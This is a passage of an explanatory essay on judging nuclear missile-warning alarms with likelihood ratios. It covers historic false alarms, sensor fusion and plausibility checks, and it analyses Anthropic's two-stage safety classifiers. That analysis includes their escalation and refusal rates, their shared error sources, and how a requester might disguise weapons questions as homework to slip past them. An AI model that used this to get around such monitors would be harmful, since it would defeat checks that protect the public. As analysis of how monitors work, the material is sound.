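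The 2% is an assumption, and the real figure would be hard to measure. By the rule of three, showing that the share is below 2% takes about 150 false alarms with no false confirmations, or 150 years at one false alarm a year. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes directly, by tracing which computers, power supplies, communication lines and training data both checks use.

### How the US system confirms a launch

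In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, Hayes (2026) examines 2011 rules from US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces. (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation.) The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018. Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since.

The instruction divides warning into three jobs. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means using details such as location and direction of flight to work out whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to the command centers. The instruction describes a trade-off between doing each job well and avoiding false reports, and says that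 "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

The main safeguard is dual phenomenology, confirming an attack through two different physical effects, here infrared heat and a radar echo. RAND, a policy research institute, explains that this screens out false alarms that arise in only one kind of sensor. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track.

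Two sensors of the same kind offer less protection against false alarms. For regional missile warning, the instruction gives its top rating only to areas that two infrared sensors cover from different angles, which helps locate a missile in three dimensions. But both sensors would pick up the heat of a jet's afterburner. The ratings also allow gaps in dual coverage. A satellite or radar system rates "green" if it covers at least 75% of the area from which an attack might come. If the satellite and radar systems each cover exactly 75%, the area covered by both could be as little as half the total.

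The warning system sends each message over several communication paths at once to make sure it gets through, and software at the receiving end deletes the duplicates. Without that software, one false detection could arrive twice and look like two detections that confirm each other. The second copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is as likely to arrive after a false detection as after a real one.

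A control station in Colorado combines the infrared data into event reports for both strategic warning and the separate regional system, which accepts more false reports in exchange for speed. Hayes points out that bad data or a cyberattack there could affect both. Hart and Goldwater describe another bottleneck in the 1980 system. The satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four major command posts. The northern radars that watched for land-based missiles sent theirs only to NORAD, which analyzed the data and passed on the results, so radar confirmation of a land-based attack depended on NORAD's computers.

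### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing entered NORAD's live display, which showed a Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the direct feeds from satellites and radars did not match the display. The sensors were working normally and had detected no missiles. It mattered that they were working, because a broken sensor detects nothing whether or not there is an attack. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes.

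By then, people outside the command posts had begun to act on the alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD launched ten fighters and that the president's airborne command post took off without him. It also quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House aide, who wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that no other warning system showed launches.

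According to the National Security Archive, software that was testing NORAD's computers got into the live display, and nobody knew how. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the precise failure, which could have been human error, computer error or both. The remedy was to move testing elsewhere. GAO, the congressional audit agency, put the cost of a separate test facility at $16 million in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

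The facility did not open until September 1980, and test data passed as real twice more before then. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On March 5, the computer at a new radar site mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day, an operator in Australia followed a wrong order and set a switch that sent out test data as live data. A general was monitoring each test, and before the second, the testers had notified all users 72 hours ahead and opened a voice line to them. Staff recognized both errors at once. Knowing that a test is under way lowers the probability that an alarm is real, because a false alarm becomes a much more likely explanation. It could also lead officers to dismiss a real attack that began during a test.

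The alarms of May and June 1980 came instead from the faulty chip that inserted 2s into NORAD's outgoing messages. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, explains that NORAD could not see the error because the fault was in a small computer that prepared messages for the other command posts, while NORAD's own display received its data by another route. On May 28, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On June 3, it showed two missiles, then 200, while the other command posts' screens showed none. The Pentagon's screen began to show missiles twelve minutes later, including 220 that had supposedly already landed.

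As in 1979, sensor data revealed the error, and the sensors' indicators were on the same boards as the computer's output. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as an automatic response to that conference.

NORAD then installed software to catch a repeat of the error. On June 6, while technicians were trying to reproduce the fault, the false warnings returned and the new software failed to stop them. The Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, which is more reliable than adding a software check when nobody fully understands the fault. Engineers blamed a 46-cent chip, but Brown later told Carter that they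 could not get it to fail again in tests.

The lasting remedies made the checks more independent or easier to carry out. The message NORAD sent constantly to test its lines had used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so a single wrong digit could turn it into a false warning. NORAD changed the format and added a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which it previously could not see. The Strategic Air Command had been alerting its bombers at any sign of attack. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a briefing paper for the Joint Staff, records a new rule that the command would wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the command received data directly from the sensors. GAO found in 1985 that the false reports had still not stopped.

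All these faults occurred in computers or in the handling of test data, so comparing the display with live sensors was an excellent check. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that the false alerts might have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. Hayes cites a figure of 6 to 20 missile launches detected worldwide in one quiet shift. If 12 launches came at random times in an eight-hour shift, any ten-minute window would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one. A rule that accepted any launch in the same ten minutes as confirmation would therefore have a likelihood ratio of less than 5, so a useful confirmation has to match the first report in place and direction as well as time.

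Radar and infrared sensors can also both correctly detect a rocket that is not part of an attack. The Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russian leaders in 1995 could have set off both kinds of sensor because it was hot and solid. Dual phenomenology can establish that a missile exists, but not its purpose. It is most valuable when the first alarm comes from a false image, as in 1983. Petrov doubted that alarm partly because Soviet radar showed no missiles, according to Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022).

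### Fusing the sensors with machine learning

Sensor fusion feeds data from all the sensors into one model, which gives a single answer rather than one per sensor. China's military researchers have published several studies of this approach. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that it weakens independent confirmation. China has the radars and infrared satellites needed for dual phenomenology, which is confirmation by two physically different systems, but a combined answer can make it harder for officers to trace a detection to a particular kind of sensor. With minutes to decide, they may rely on a confident combined answer instead of checking whether the two systems agree.

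Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep working when a sensor fails, and save time. Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose a satellite and a radar each produce a faint reading with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, too weak to pass either sensor's threshold. If the readings are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is a million, which raises the probability of an attack in a ten-minute window from 2 in 10 million to about 16%. A rule that requires two separate alarms would report nothing and could miss an attack.

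A danger of fusion is that one very confident sensor can outweigh another that detects nothing. Suppose the model assigns a likelihood ratio of 100 million to a satellite reading and 0.05 to the radar's failure to detect anything. The fused probability of an attack is about 49%. But that satellite ratio is right only if such a reading occurs falsely less than once in 1,900 years. If it occurs falsely once a year, the correct probability is about 1 in 2,000. A model trained on simulated attacks and a few years of quiet data cannot learn how often its satellites will fail in a new way, so its confidence in one sensor is a poor reason to override the other.

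A fused model would also have been vulnerable to the 1979 fault. If someone feeds it a well-made simulation of an attack, every input will agree because one program produced them all. NORAD's officers had raw data from sensors that the simulation had not reached. A fused system can keep that safeguard if it shows each sensor's own reading alongside the combined score.

There is little evidence about China's actual procedures. Richter and Tom rely largely on technical papers, many of them about recognizing missiles, which do not show what officers must confirm before a launch. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language writings on AI, in which Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections. But Chinese military writers have also warned publicly about past false alarms, and in 2024 Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions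 to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom concede that high confidence is impossible. They would revise their view if they found separate algorithms for each kind of sensor, or evidence that fused results serve only as advice.

### Two-stage classifiers in an AI service

AI companies also check alarms to reduce costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name comes from a "constitution", written rules about what the model may and may not discuss that Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

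The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the language model's internal activations as it writes. It adds almost nothing to the cost because the model has already computed the activations. During training, the probe's scores are averages over 16 tokens, so one odd word is less likely to flag a whole conversation. If the running score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a separate language model that reads the user's request together with the reply. The system then combines the two scores on the log-odds scale:

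final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads only to a closer look. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this escalation to passing a case to a manager. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025. The first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic reports that the system adds roughly 1% to compute use.

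Anthropic reports that the new system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the 0.38% it published for the original system. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the earlier design themselves, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop is about a third. A single large classifier applied to every exchange refused 0.038%, slightly less than the new system, but needed about 40 times as much computing. Judging by refusals alone, the main benefit of staging is that it needs less computing.

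Suppose, for illustration, that one exchange in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and that the system catches every one.

| Stage | Exchanges per million | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |
| Escalated by the probe | 55,000 | at most 1 in 55,000 |
| Refused | 500 | at most 1 in 500 |

The probe's likelihood ratio is at most 18, and the second stage multiplies it by at most 110, for a combined maximum of about 2,000. If one exchange in a million were harmful, at most 0.2% of refusals would be correct. If one in 10,000 were harmful, up to 20% would be correct. If one in 1,000 were harmful, the system would miss at least half of the harmful exchanges, because it refuses only one exchange in 2,000.

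If one exchange in a million is harmful, a company that wanted half its flags to be correct would need a third check with a likelihood ratio of about 500, and that check would have to be very independent of the earlier stages. If it repeated even 1% of their mistakes, its likelihood ratio could not exceed 100, and at most 17% of the remaining flags would be correct. A human reviewer might provide such a check in some cases, but a reviewer who sees the classifier's score first may simply agree with it.

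Cunningham and colleagues tested whether their two stages, a probe on the model's activations and a separate classifier, are independent. They compared how classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain harmful information. The probe's rankings agreed less with the separate classifier's than the rankings of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, although the probe used far less compute. This suggests that the activations contain information that a classifier reading only the text does not use.

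That comparison used attempts to obtain harmful information, whereas the share of refusals that are correct depends mainly on harmless conversations that both stages flag by mistake. The two stages probably share sources of error on those conversations, because both learned from examples generated from the same constitution, and another classifier built on its rules supplied the probe's training labels. If the rules make ordinary questions about viruses look suspicious, both stages may learn the same mistake. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A more useful test would take a random sample of harmless exchanges that the probe escalated, and compare how often the second stage flags them with how often it flags harmless exchanges in general.

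A two-stage system can also miss real threats, because the second classifier never examines an exchange that the probe lets through. If the probe caught 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage caught 95% of those, the system would catch about 90%. Setting the first threshold low limits that loss, though it means more escalations. An earlier version, which used a small language model instead of a probe as its first stage, escalated about 10% of traffic. OpenAI's first stage, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, is a filter that checks only whether the conversation is about a dangerous subject such as biology. Such a filter may flag many students and doctors, but it lets the second stage examine nearly every exchange that could be harmful.

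## Asking whether the detected attack makes sense

A second sensor helps to establish that something is really in the sky. An officer can also ask whether the attack on the screen is one that an enemy would launch. This structural plausibility check needs no extra equipment, and it enters the calculation as another likelihood ratio:

P(alarm looks like this | real attack) / P(alarm looks like this | fault)

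"Fault" here means anything that sets off the alarm without an attack, such as a broken chip, a test or the rising moon. People who apply the check by instinct usually consider only the top of the fraction, which is whether an enemy would attack this way. The bottom, which is whether a fault would look like this, matters just as much, because a strange-looking attack is evidence of a fault only if faults tend to look strange in the same way.

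### What to compare

Officers can first check the number of missiles and their launch sites, since both appear on the screen at once. An attacker who wants to destroy the other side's missiles on the ground needs hundreds of warheads from many bases, while glare or a bad circuit can produce false detections of any number of missiles from anywhere. A missile flying away from a country is also unlikely to be attacking it. Timing can suggest a fault too. The 1960 alarm at Thule came as the moon rose, and an alarm that starts at sunrise or during a scheduled test deserves extra suspicion. The political context also made a real attack less likely in the Thule case, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York visiting the United Nations at the time, as Sweeney (2022) points out in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*.

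Some patterns are physically impossible. No real attack could consist of 2,020 missiles that vanish after six seconds, as happened on the Strategic Air Command's screen in May 1980. In a real attack, warheads would also rise into the radars' view and later explode at predictable times. When the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed, nothing had exploded.

An officer whose prior already reflects a calm year should not count the calm again here. The check should include context only when it adds new information about this particular alarm, as Khrushchev's whereabouts did.

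### Dividing the odds by fifty

The lone alarm in the missile example has a 1% chance of being real. If 1% of real first strikes and 50% of faults would look implausible to a trained officer, an alarm that looks implausible has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 divided by 0.5, or 0.02. This divides the odds of an attack by 50, from 1:99 to 1:4,950, so the probability falls from 1% to about 1 in 5,000. If 10% of real strikes would look implausible, the odds are divided by only 5, and the probability falls to about 1 in 500.

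The table repeats the calculation for three starting probabilities, assuming each time that half of all faults look implausible. The 19% comes from the earlier example of a 30-day crisis, and the 90% from an alarm that a fully independent radar has confirmed.

| Chance of attack before the check | If 1% of real strikes look implausible | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lone alarm) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
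| 19% (lone alarm in a crisis) | 0.5% | 4.5% | 19% | 32% |
| 90% (radar has confirmed) | 16% | 65% | 90% | 95% |

When a single sensor raises an alarm in calm times, an attack is very unlikely whether 1% or 10% of real strikes would look implausible. Once a radar has confirmed the alarm, the probability of an attack is 16% if the figure is 1% and 65% if it is 10%, and choosing between them requires a guess about the enemy's habits. Even the 16% may be too low, because a false alarm on both satellite and radar has an unusual cause, perhaps a stray rocket, and may look implausible less than half the time.

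Passing the check raises the probability that an alarm is real much less than failing lowers it. In the first set of figures, 99% of real strikes and 50% of faults look plausible, so passing only about doubles the odds, raising a 1% probability to about 2%. Many faults pass because they come from simulated attacks, which people design to look real, such as the one that reached NORAD's live display in November 1979. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a Soviet equivalent. On January 13, 1978, a senior Communist Party official was visiting a radar site in the Far East, and the unit's commander showed off the system by running its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. A command center called it off about seven minutes before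 the missiles would have landed.

Like readings from related sensors, the parts of this check may not be independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios is risky. Suppose an alarm shows few missiles, all from one base, launched one after another, and each of these features appears in 10% of real strikes and 50% of faults. Treating the three as independent divides the odds of a real attack by 125, which lowers a 1% probability to about 1 in 12,000. But a small strike would probably come from a single base, and one patch of bright cloud could produce all three features. The three are then close to a single piece of evidence, and the odds should be divided by something closer to 5.

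Operators can use their logs of false alarms to estimate how often a fault looks like an implausible attack. They have no such log of real strikes, so they have to use war plans, doctrine and judgment, or possibly an AI model's prediction of what an adversary would do, to estimate how often a real strike would look implausible.

### Five missiles from Montana

Stanislav Petrov was commanding the shift at Serpukhov-15, the control center south of Moscow for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites, when a siren sounded shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983. A red screen showed the word "launch". The system then reported four more launches, and the computer changed its warning to a missile strike. It rated the alert's reliability as "highest", Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

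*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) offers a physical explanation for the false alarm. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km above northern Europe and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. Soviet designers had chosen this angle because the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from clouds. But near the autumn equinox, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed straight at the sun. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and as more of them did so, the number of reported launches rose from one to five. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits the finding of the Soviet investigators, who reportedly blamed software that misread the signal in difficult lighting.

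If the explanation is right, this fault should have produced reports of a few launches in a row from a single base, as happened here. Nobody on duty knew about the fault, so Petrov could not have used it to estimate the bottom of the fraction. He had to rely on a general sense that the system made mistakes.

Petrov gave several reasons for his decision over the years, and they affect different terms in Bayes' rule. He thought a sudden American attack was unlikely even with relations so bad, which is a judgment about the prior. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier and its operators distrusted it, so a false alarm was more likely and the alarm was weaker evidence of an attack. Other observers had not confirmed an attack, which is evidence from independent sensors.

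Two of Petrov's reasons were plausibility checks. He believed that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also thought the alert looked too good. A detection had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he told the BBC he doubted it could have passed them all under the circumstances. The policy institute Chatham House cites a later account that the system could not technically have given its top rating in those conditions.

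The lack of radar confirmation is the weakest of the reasons. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of an attack and the radars about 15, so missiles from Montana would have stayed below the radars' horizon for roughly the first 15 minutes. Petrov decided in less than five minutes. The radars would have shown nothing by then whether or not an attack was under way, so the lack of confirmation had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

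Accounts of the night disagree on several points. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) gives the small number of missiles as Petrov's main reason, but he told the BBC that the strength and clarity of the alert made him suspicious. According to Podvig, the crew looked at the satellite's own picture and saw no launch. Chatham House writes that bad weather prevented a visual check and that readings from other satellites matched the first one. If they did match, Petrov dismissed more evidence than most retellings mention. In the BBC's account, he decided not to report the launches, whereas Podvig concludes that the alarm went up the chain automatically and Petrov's assessment followed it. These accounts rest largely on interviews that Petrov gave after he knew the alarm was false, and hindsight may have made his reasons seem clearer.

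Petrov did not claim to have been certain. In a 2004 interview carried by the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, he said he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and in 2013 he put the odds at 50-50. He probably meant that he did not know, since literal even odds are hard to reconcile with his reasons. To end at even odds, he must have thought an attack 98% likely before considering the implausible pattern if that pattern divided the odds by 50, or 83% likely if it divided them by 5. If he instead started from a 1% chance that the alarm was real, reaching even odds would take evidence 99 times as likely in an attack as in a fault, by Pollanen's formula, and most of what he noticed suggested a fault.

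### One rocket from Norway

On January 25, 1995, a radar near Olenegorsk, in Russia's far northwest, detected a rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain why it resembled a Trident, the US Navy's submarine-launched missile. The first two of its four stages fell away below the radar's horizon. The third also burned out below the horizon, but coasted up into view behind the fourth, much as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the rest of the missile. The fourth stage then flew at the speed and height of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone where a Trident would.

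The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* reports that a computer compared the rocket's track with a stored database and identified the rocket as a Trident missile. This automated plausibility check gave the wrong answer because the database apparently held nothing else that flew that way. The rocket was considerably larger than any previously launched from the site.

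A single missile heading away from Russia should have looked like a mistake by Petrov's reasoning, but its path crossed the route that land-based American missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above that route could have blinded the Russian radars just before a much larger attack. An officer who had that plan in mind would expect to see a single missile that was not aimed at Russia.

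Suppose, for illustration, that one real attack in ten would open with a launch of this size and direction, and that one false alarm in a hundred would look like one. Detecting such a launch then multiplies the odds of a real attack by ten, raising a 1% probability to about 9%. The launch's size and direction can therefore be evidence for an attack, even though a naive check would count them against one.

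Russia and the United States were on good terms and had agreed in 1994 to stop aiming their missiles at each other. On December 21, 1994, the Norwegian government sent its neighbors a letter announcing a launch between January 15 and February 10 and listing the areas where the stages would fall. The letter apparently never reached the radar crew. Knowing about the announcement would have changed the calculation far more than good relations did, because a rocket rising from Andøya during those weeks was almost certainly the one Norway had announced. The bottom of the fraction would have risen from 1 in 100 to nearly 1.

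Without the letter, the Russians had to wait to see whether a larger attack followed, since a blinding shot makes sense only as the start of one. Russian satellites were watching the missile fields in the continental United States and saw no launches there, but they could not see the parts of the Atlantic and Pacific from which submarines might fire. Forden and colleagues cite reports that Russian leaders followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its path, before ending the alert. Tridents fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected them. According to EUCOM, the US military's European command, Russian doctrine reportedly gave President Boris Yeltsin ten minutes to decide. Context did settle the question, but that may have taken all the time available.

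Accounts differ on how high the alarm went. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal that connects Russian leaders in an emergency, for the first time. Podvig thinks aides probably demonstrated it to him a day after the launch. *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) collects views of the danger that range from a former CIA official's "single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" to Podvig's rating of 3 out of 10. It also quotes a Russian officer who said the crew saw the rocket heading for Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and concluded that nothing unusual was needed. If Podvig and that officer are right, people well below Yeltsin resolved the alarm from the rocket's direction alone, and the case is weaker evidence that context can fail.

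### Small attacks in real war plans

Petrov had heard in many briefings that an American attack would be massive, according to Russia Matters. His estimate of how often a real strike would look like five missiles therefore relied on a Soviet theory of American planning. Other parts of the Soviet system allowed for smaller attacks. The warning system had separate alarms for a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. Soviet leaders feared a decapitating strike, one that kills the leadership before it can order a response, and their engineers built backup command posts and special missiles that could send launch orders directly to the silos. Chatham House concludes that in 1983 nobody could completely rule out a limited American first strike.

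This is a good reason to assume that 10% of real strikes look too small, instead of 1%, but it doesn't make every small alarm credible. A planner who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership would value surprise, and a missile from Montana takes about half an hour to arrive. Submarines close to the coast were a better choice, as were the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to deploy in Europe. A small alarm is best compared with the most sensible small attack an enemy could plan. Five land-based missiles from one inland base are a poor match for such an attack, though the lone Norwegian rocket matched one quite well.

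The sensors' limits also affect the probability. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the Russian system could detect a massive attack but was unreliable for individual launches. For an alarm showing exactly five missiles to be real, an enemy must have launched a small attack and the satellites must have caught all of it, which makes the pattern even less likely.

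A few real missiles might also come from an accident or a rogue crew. An officer who reasons that no government would start a war this way has ruled out only a planned attack, and missiles could still be on their way. The officer should report separately on whether missiles are coming and whether the launch was planned, since even an unauthorized launch is a reason to warn the target cities.

The harm from a wrong dismissal depends on what the defender does next. According to Podvig, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. On a warning, leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command that made a launch order possible. The assumption in one Soviet document was that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that they could still destroy 80 American targets. In Korducki (2025), *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear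 Armageddon*, Podvig says that nobody would have launched on the information from Petrov's satellites. A country that plans to launch before the first warhead lands can't correct a wrong dismissal in the same way. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that missiles are on their way, though Podvig doubts that actual procedures have changed much.

### Attackers who imitate a fault

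An enemy who knows that officers dismiss small or strange attacks can plan one. Suppose that a tenth of attackers deliberately make their strike look like a fault, and that 1% of other strikes look that way by chance. About 11% of real strikes would then fail the check, and a lone alarm that failed it would have about a 1 in 450 chance of being real, compared with 1 in 5,000 if no attacker did this. If half of attackers did so, an officer would learn nothing from the check. If all of them did, a faulty-looking alarm would be slightly more likely to be real than an ordinary one (last column of the table).

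A nuclear attacker who sends only five missiles so that the strike looks like a glitch gives up the main benefit of striking first, because nearly all of the victim's forces survive. Some small strikes would still be valuable, such as a shot to blind the radars or an attack on the leadership. Any list of patterns to check should include these separately, with a much higher probability than an ordinary five-missile strike.

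An attacker might instead launch a full strike and corrupt the data. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that neural networks can misidentify specially crafted false inputs with high confidence. They discuss this as a weakness of machine learning in general, but an intruder could use it to make real missiles look like sun glare, or to fill a screen with numbers as absurd as those of June 1980. Officers who had learned to disregard such numbers would dismiss the attack.

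A military exercise can serve as cover too. Soviet intelligence officers noticed that NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983 used new message formats and long radio silences, and the authorities suspected that these changes hid a real attack. They were wrong, but their reasoning was sound in principle, because an attacker would want the victim to have a harmless explanation ready. Similarly, if officers automatically dismiss any rocket launched from an announced research site, that site becomes a good place to attack from. Officers should therefore still compare the rocket's track with the announced one.

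Attackers give up far less by disguising themselves outside nuclear war. A customer who wants an AI model's help with a weapon can phrase each question as homework, and an intruder can copy files during the nightly backup, without losing much. The share of real attackers who look harmless may therefore be close to the share of harmless people who do, in which case a first look at the context adds almost no evidence about whether the alarm is real.

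The later consequences of a real attack are harder to fake than its first signs. Five real missiles can look like a glitch on a satellite's screen, but they must eventually rise above the radar horizon. Someone building a weapon must at some point ask for steps that no homework requires. An officer or analyst who dismisses an alarm as implausible should therefore keep the case open until those consequences would have appeared. Petrov had to wait for them, and he told the BBC that he knew he was right only 23 minutes later.

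### A record without a real attack

Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so everyone who dismissed one was right. An officer who dismissed all alarms without looking at them would have the same perfect record as Petrov. The famous cases can help show how often faults look implausible as attacks, but not how often real attacks would look implausible.

Even the 50% assumed above for the share of false alarms that look implausible is uncertain. Of six well-known false alarms, three looked implausible: the massive attack that the Thule radar reported while Khrushchev was in New York, the jumping numbers of June 1980, and Petrov's five missiles. The other three looked plausible, or at least fitted a known plan: the simulated Chinese attack of 1978, the simulated Soviet attack of 1979, and the Norwegian rocket. Three out of six matches the assumed 50%, but with so few cases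 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. At 12%, an implausible pattern would divide the odds of a real attack by 12 if 1% of real strikes look implausible, and would barely change them if 10% do. The six are also a poor sample, because a false alarm is more likely to become famous if there is a good story behind its dismissal. Podvig writes that alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, and a full log of them would give a better estimate.

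People have also wrongly dismissed real attacks outside nuclear warning. On the morning of December 7, 1941, an American radar crew in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor, and the duty officer told them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers. Plausibility can also make a false identification more convincing. On September 1, 1983, Soviet controllers tracking an American spy plane near Kamchatka lost it and picked up a Korean airliner, which also had four engines. According to Chatham House, a Soviet fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, which would be odd for a spy plane, but the controllers did not reconsider. The pilot shot the airliner down, killing all 269 people on board.

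In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that all but one recognized it as a mistake. This shows good judgment only if the same officers would have obeyed a genuine order. If they would have ignored that too, their judgment had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it did not help distinguish real orders from false ones. Drills could test this, but only if the officers believed that the simulated order or attack might be real. Such drills can themselves cause false alarms, as in 1978, when an unannounced simulation sent the false Chinese attack to the General Staff.

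## Whether an AI model can predict what an adversary would do

A plausibility check needs a prediction of how the enemy would attack. An AI model could make one quickly, but naming the enemy's most likely move would not be enough.

### A probability for every form of attack

To judge an alarm, the model has to estimate how often a real attack would put this pattern on the screen. For each form an attack could take, it needs the form's share of all attacks and the chance that the form would produce the pattern. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives the top of the fraction in the plausibility check:

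P(pattern | attack) = sum over all forms of P(form | attack) × P(pattern | form)

Suppose the screen shows a handful of missiles from one inland base. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Form of attack | Share of attacks | Chance of this pattern | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive strike | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Submarine strike on the leadership | 7% | 0.1% | 0.007% |
| Small strike from land | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
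| Accident or rogue crew | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Any form nobody has listed | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.6% |

If a tenth of faults would show the same pattern, seeing it divides the odds of an attack by about 17. The massive strike makes up 90% of attacks but supplies only 15% of the probability that an attack would show this pattern, so a model could predict the usual attack perfectly and still get the answer wrong. If the three rarest forms of attack were each five times as common, the pattern would divide the odds by only 4. The difference hardly matters for a lone alarm. But if a radar has confirmed the alarm and it has a 90% chance of being real, dividing the odds by 17 lowers that chance to 35%, while dividing them by 4 lowers it to 70%.

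A model that leaves out the last row gives unlisted attacks a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Keeping the row also means the check can divide the odds by at most 100, even if every other product falls to zero. Someone has to choose the 1% share, and no data can determine it.

### Where the predictions come from

Experts can write a library of scenarios. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), two specialists in international security wrote 151, drawing on published scholarship and two datasets of past crises and military disputes. They removed details that tied each scenario to a particular historical case, and other experts reviewed the results. A library like this, based on past crises and its writers' imaginations, can supply the rows of the table above but not the shares. Half of the 151 scenarios concern escalation because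 that domain offers the widest range of decisions, so that proportion doesn't measure how often such situations arise.

Game theory starts from payoffs. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) traces the tradition of modeling war as the result of strategic choices, which depend on the balance of power, what each side knows and whether it can commit to a promise. It also connects these theories to experiments with language models. A game-theoretic model can handle an enemy who adapts to the warning system, for example by disguising a strike as a fault. But analysts have to assume the payoffs, and the strictest models give zero probability to any attack that isn't the enemy's best choice, including accidental attacks.

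The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey softened this in 1995 with a model in which players choose better options more often, but not always. In its most common form,

P(option) is proportional to exp(λ × payoff)

where λ measures how reliably the player picks the best option. If a massive strike is worth 5 units more than a small one, the small strike is 0.7% as likely as the massive one when λ is 1, and 8% as likely when λ is 0.5. Researchers can estimate λ for laboratory games that people play many times. They have no such data for a nuclear first strike.

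A language model that plays the adversary draws on histories, doctrine, strategic theory and fiction, and on later training that shapes how it answers. It can fill in every row of the table in seconds, but its answers can change for reasons unrelated to the enemy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

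### Payne's crisis games

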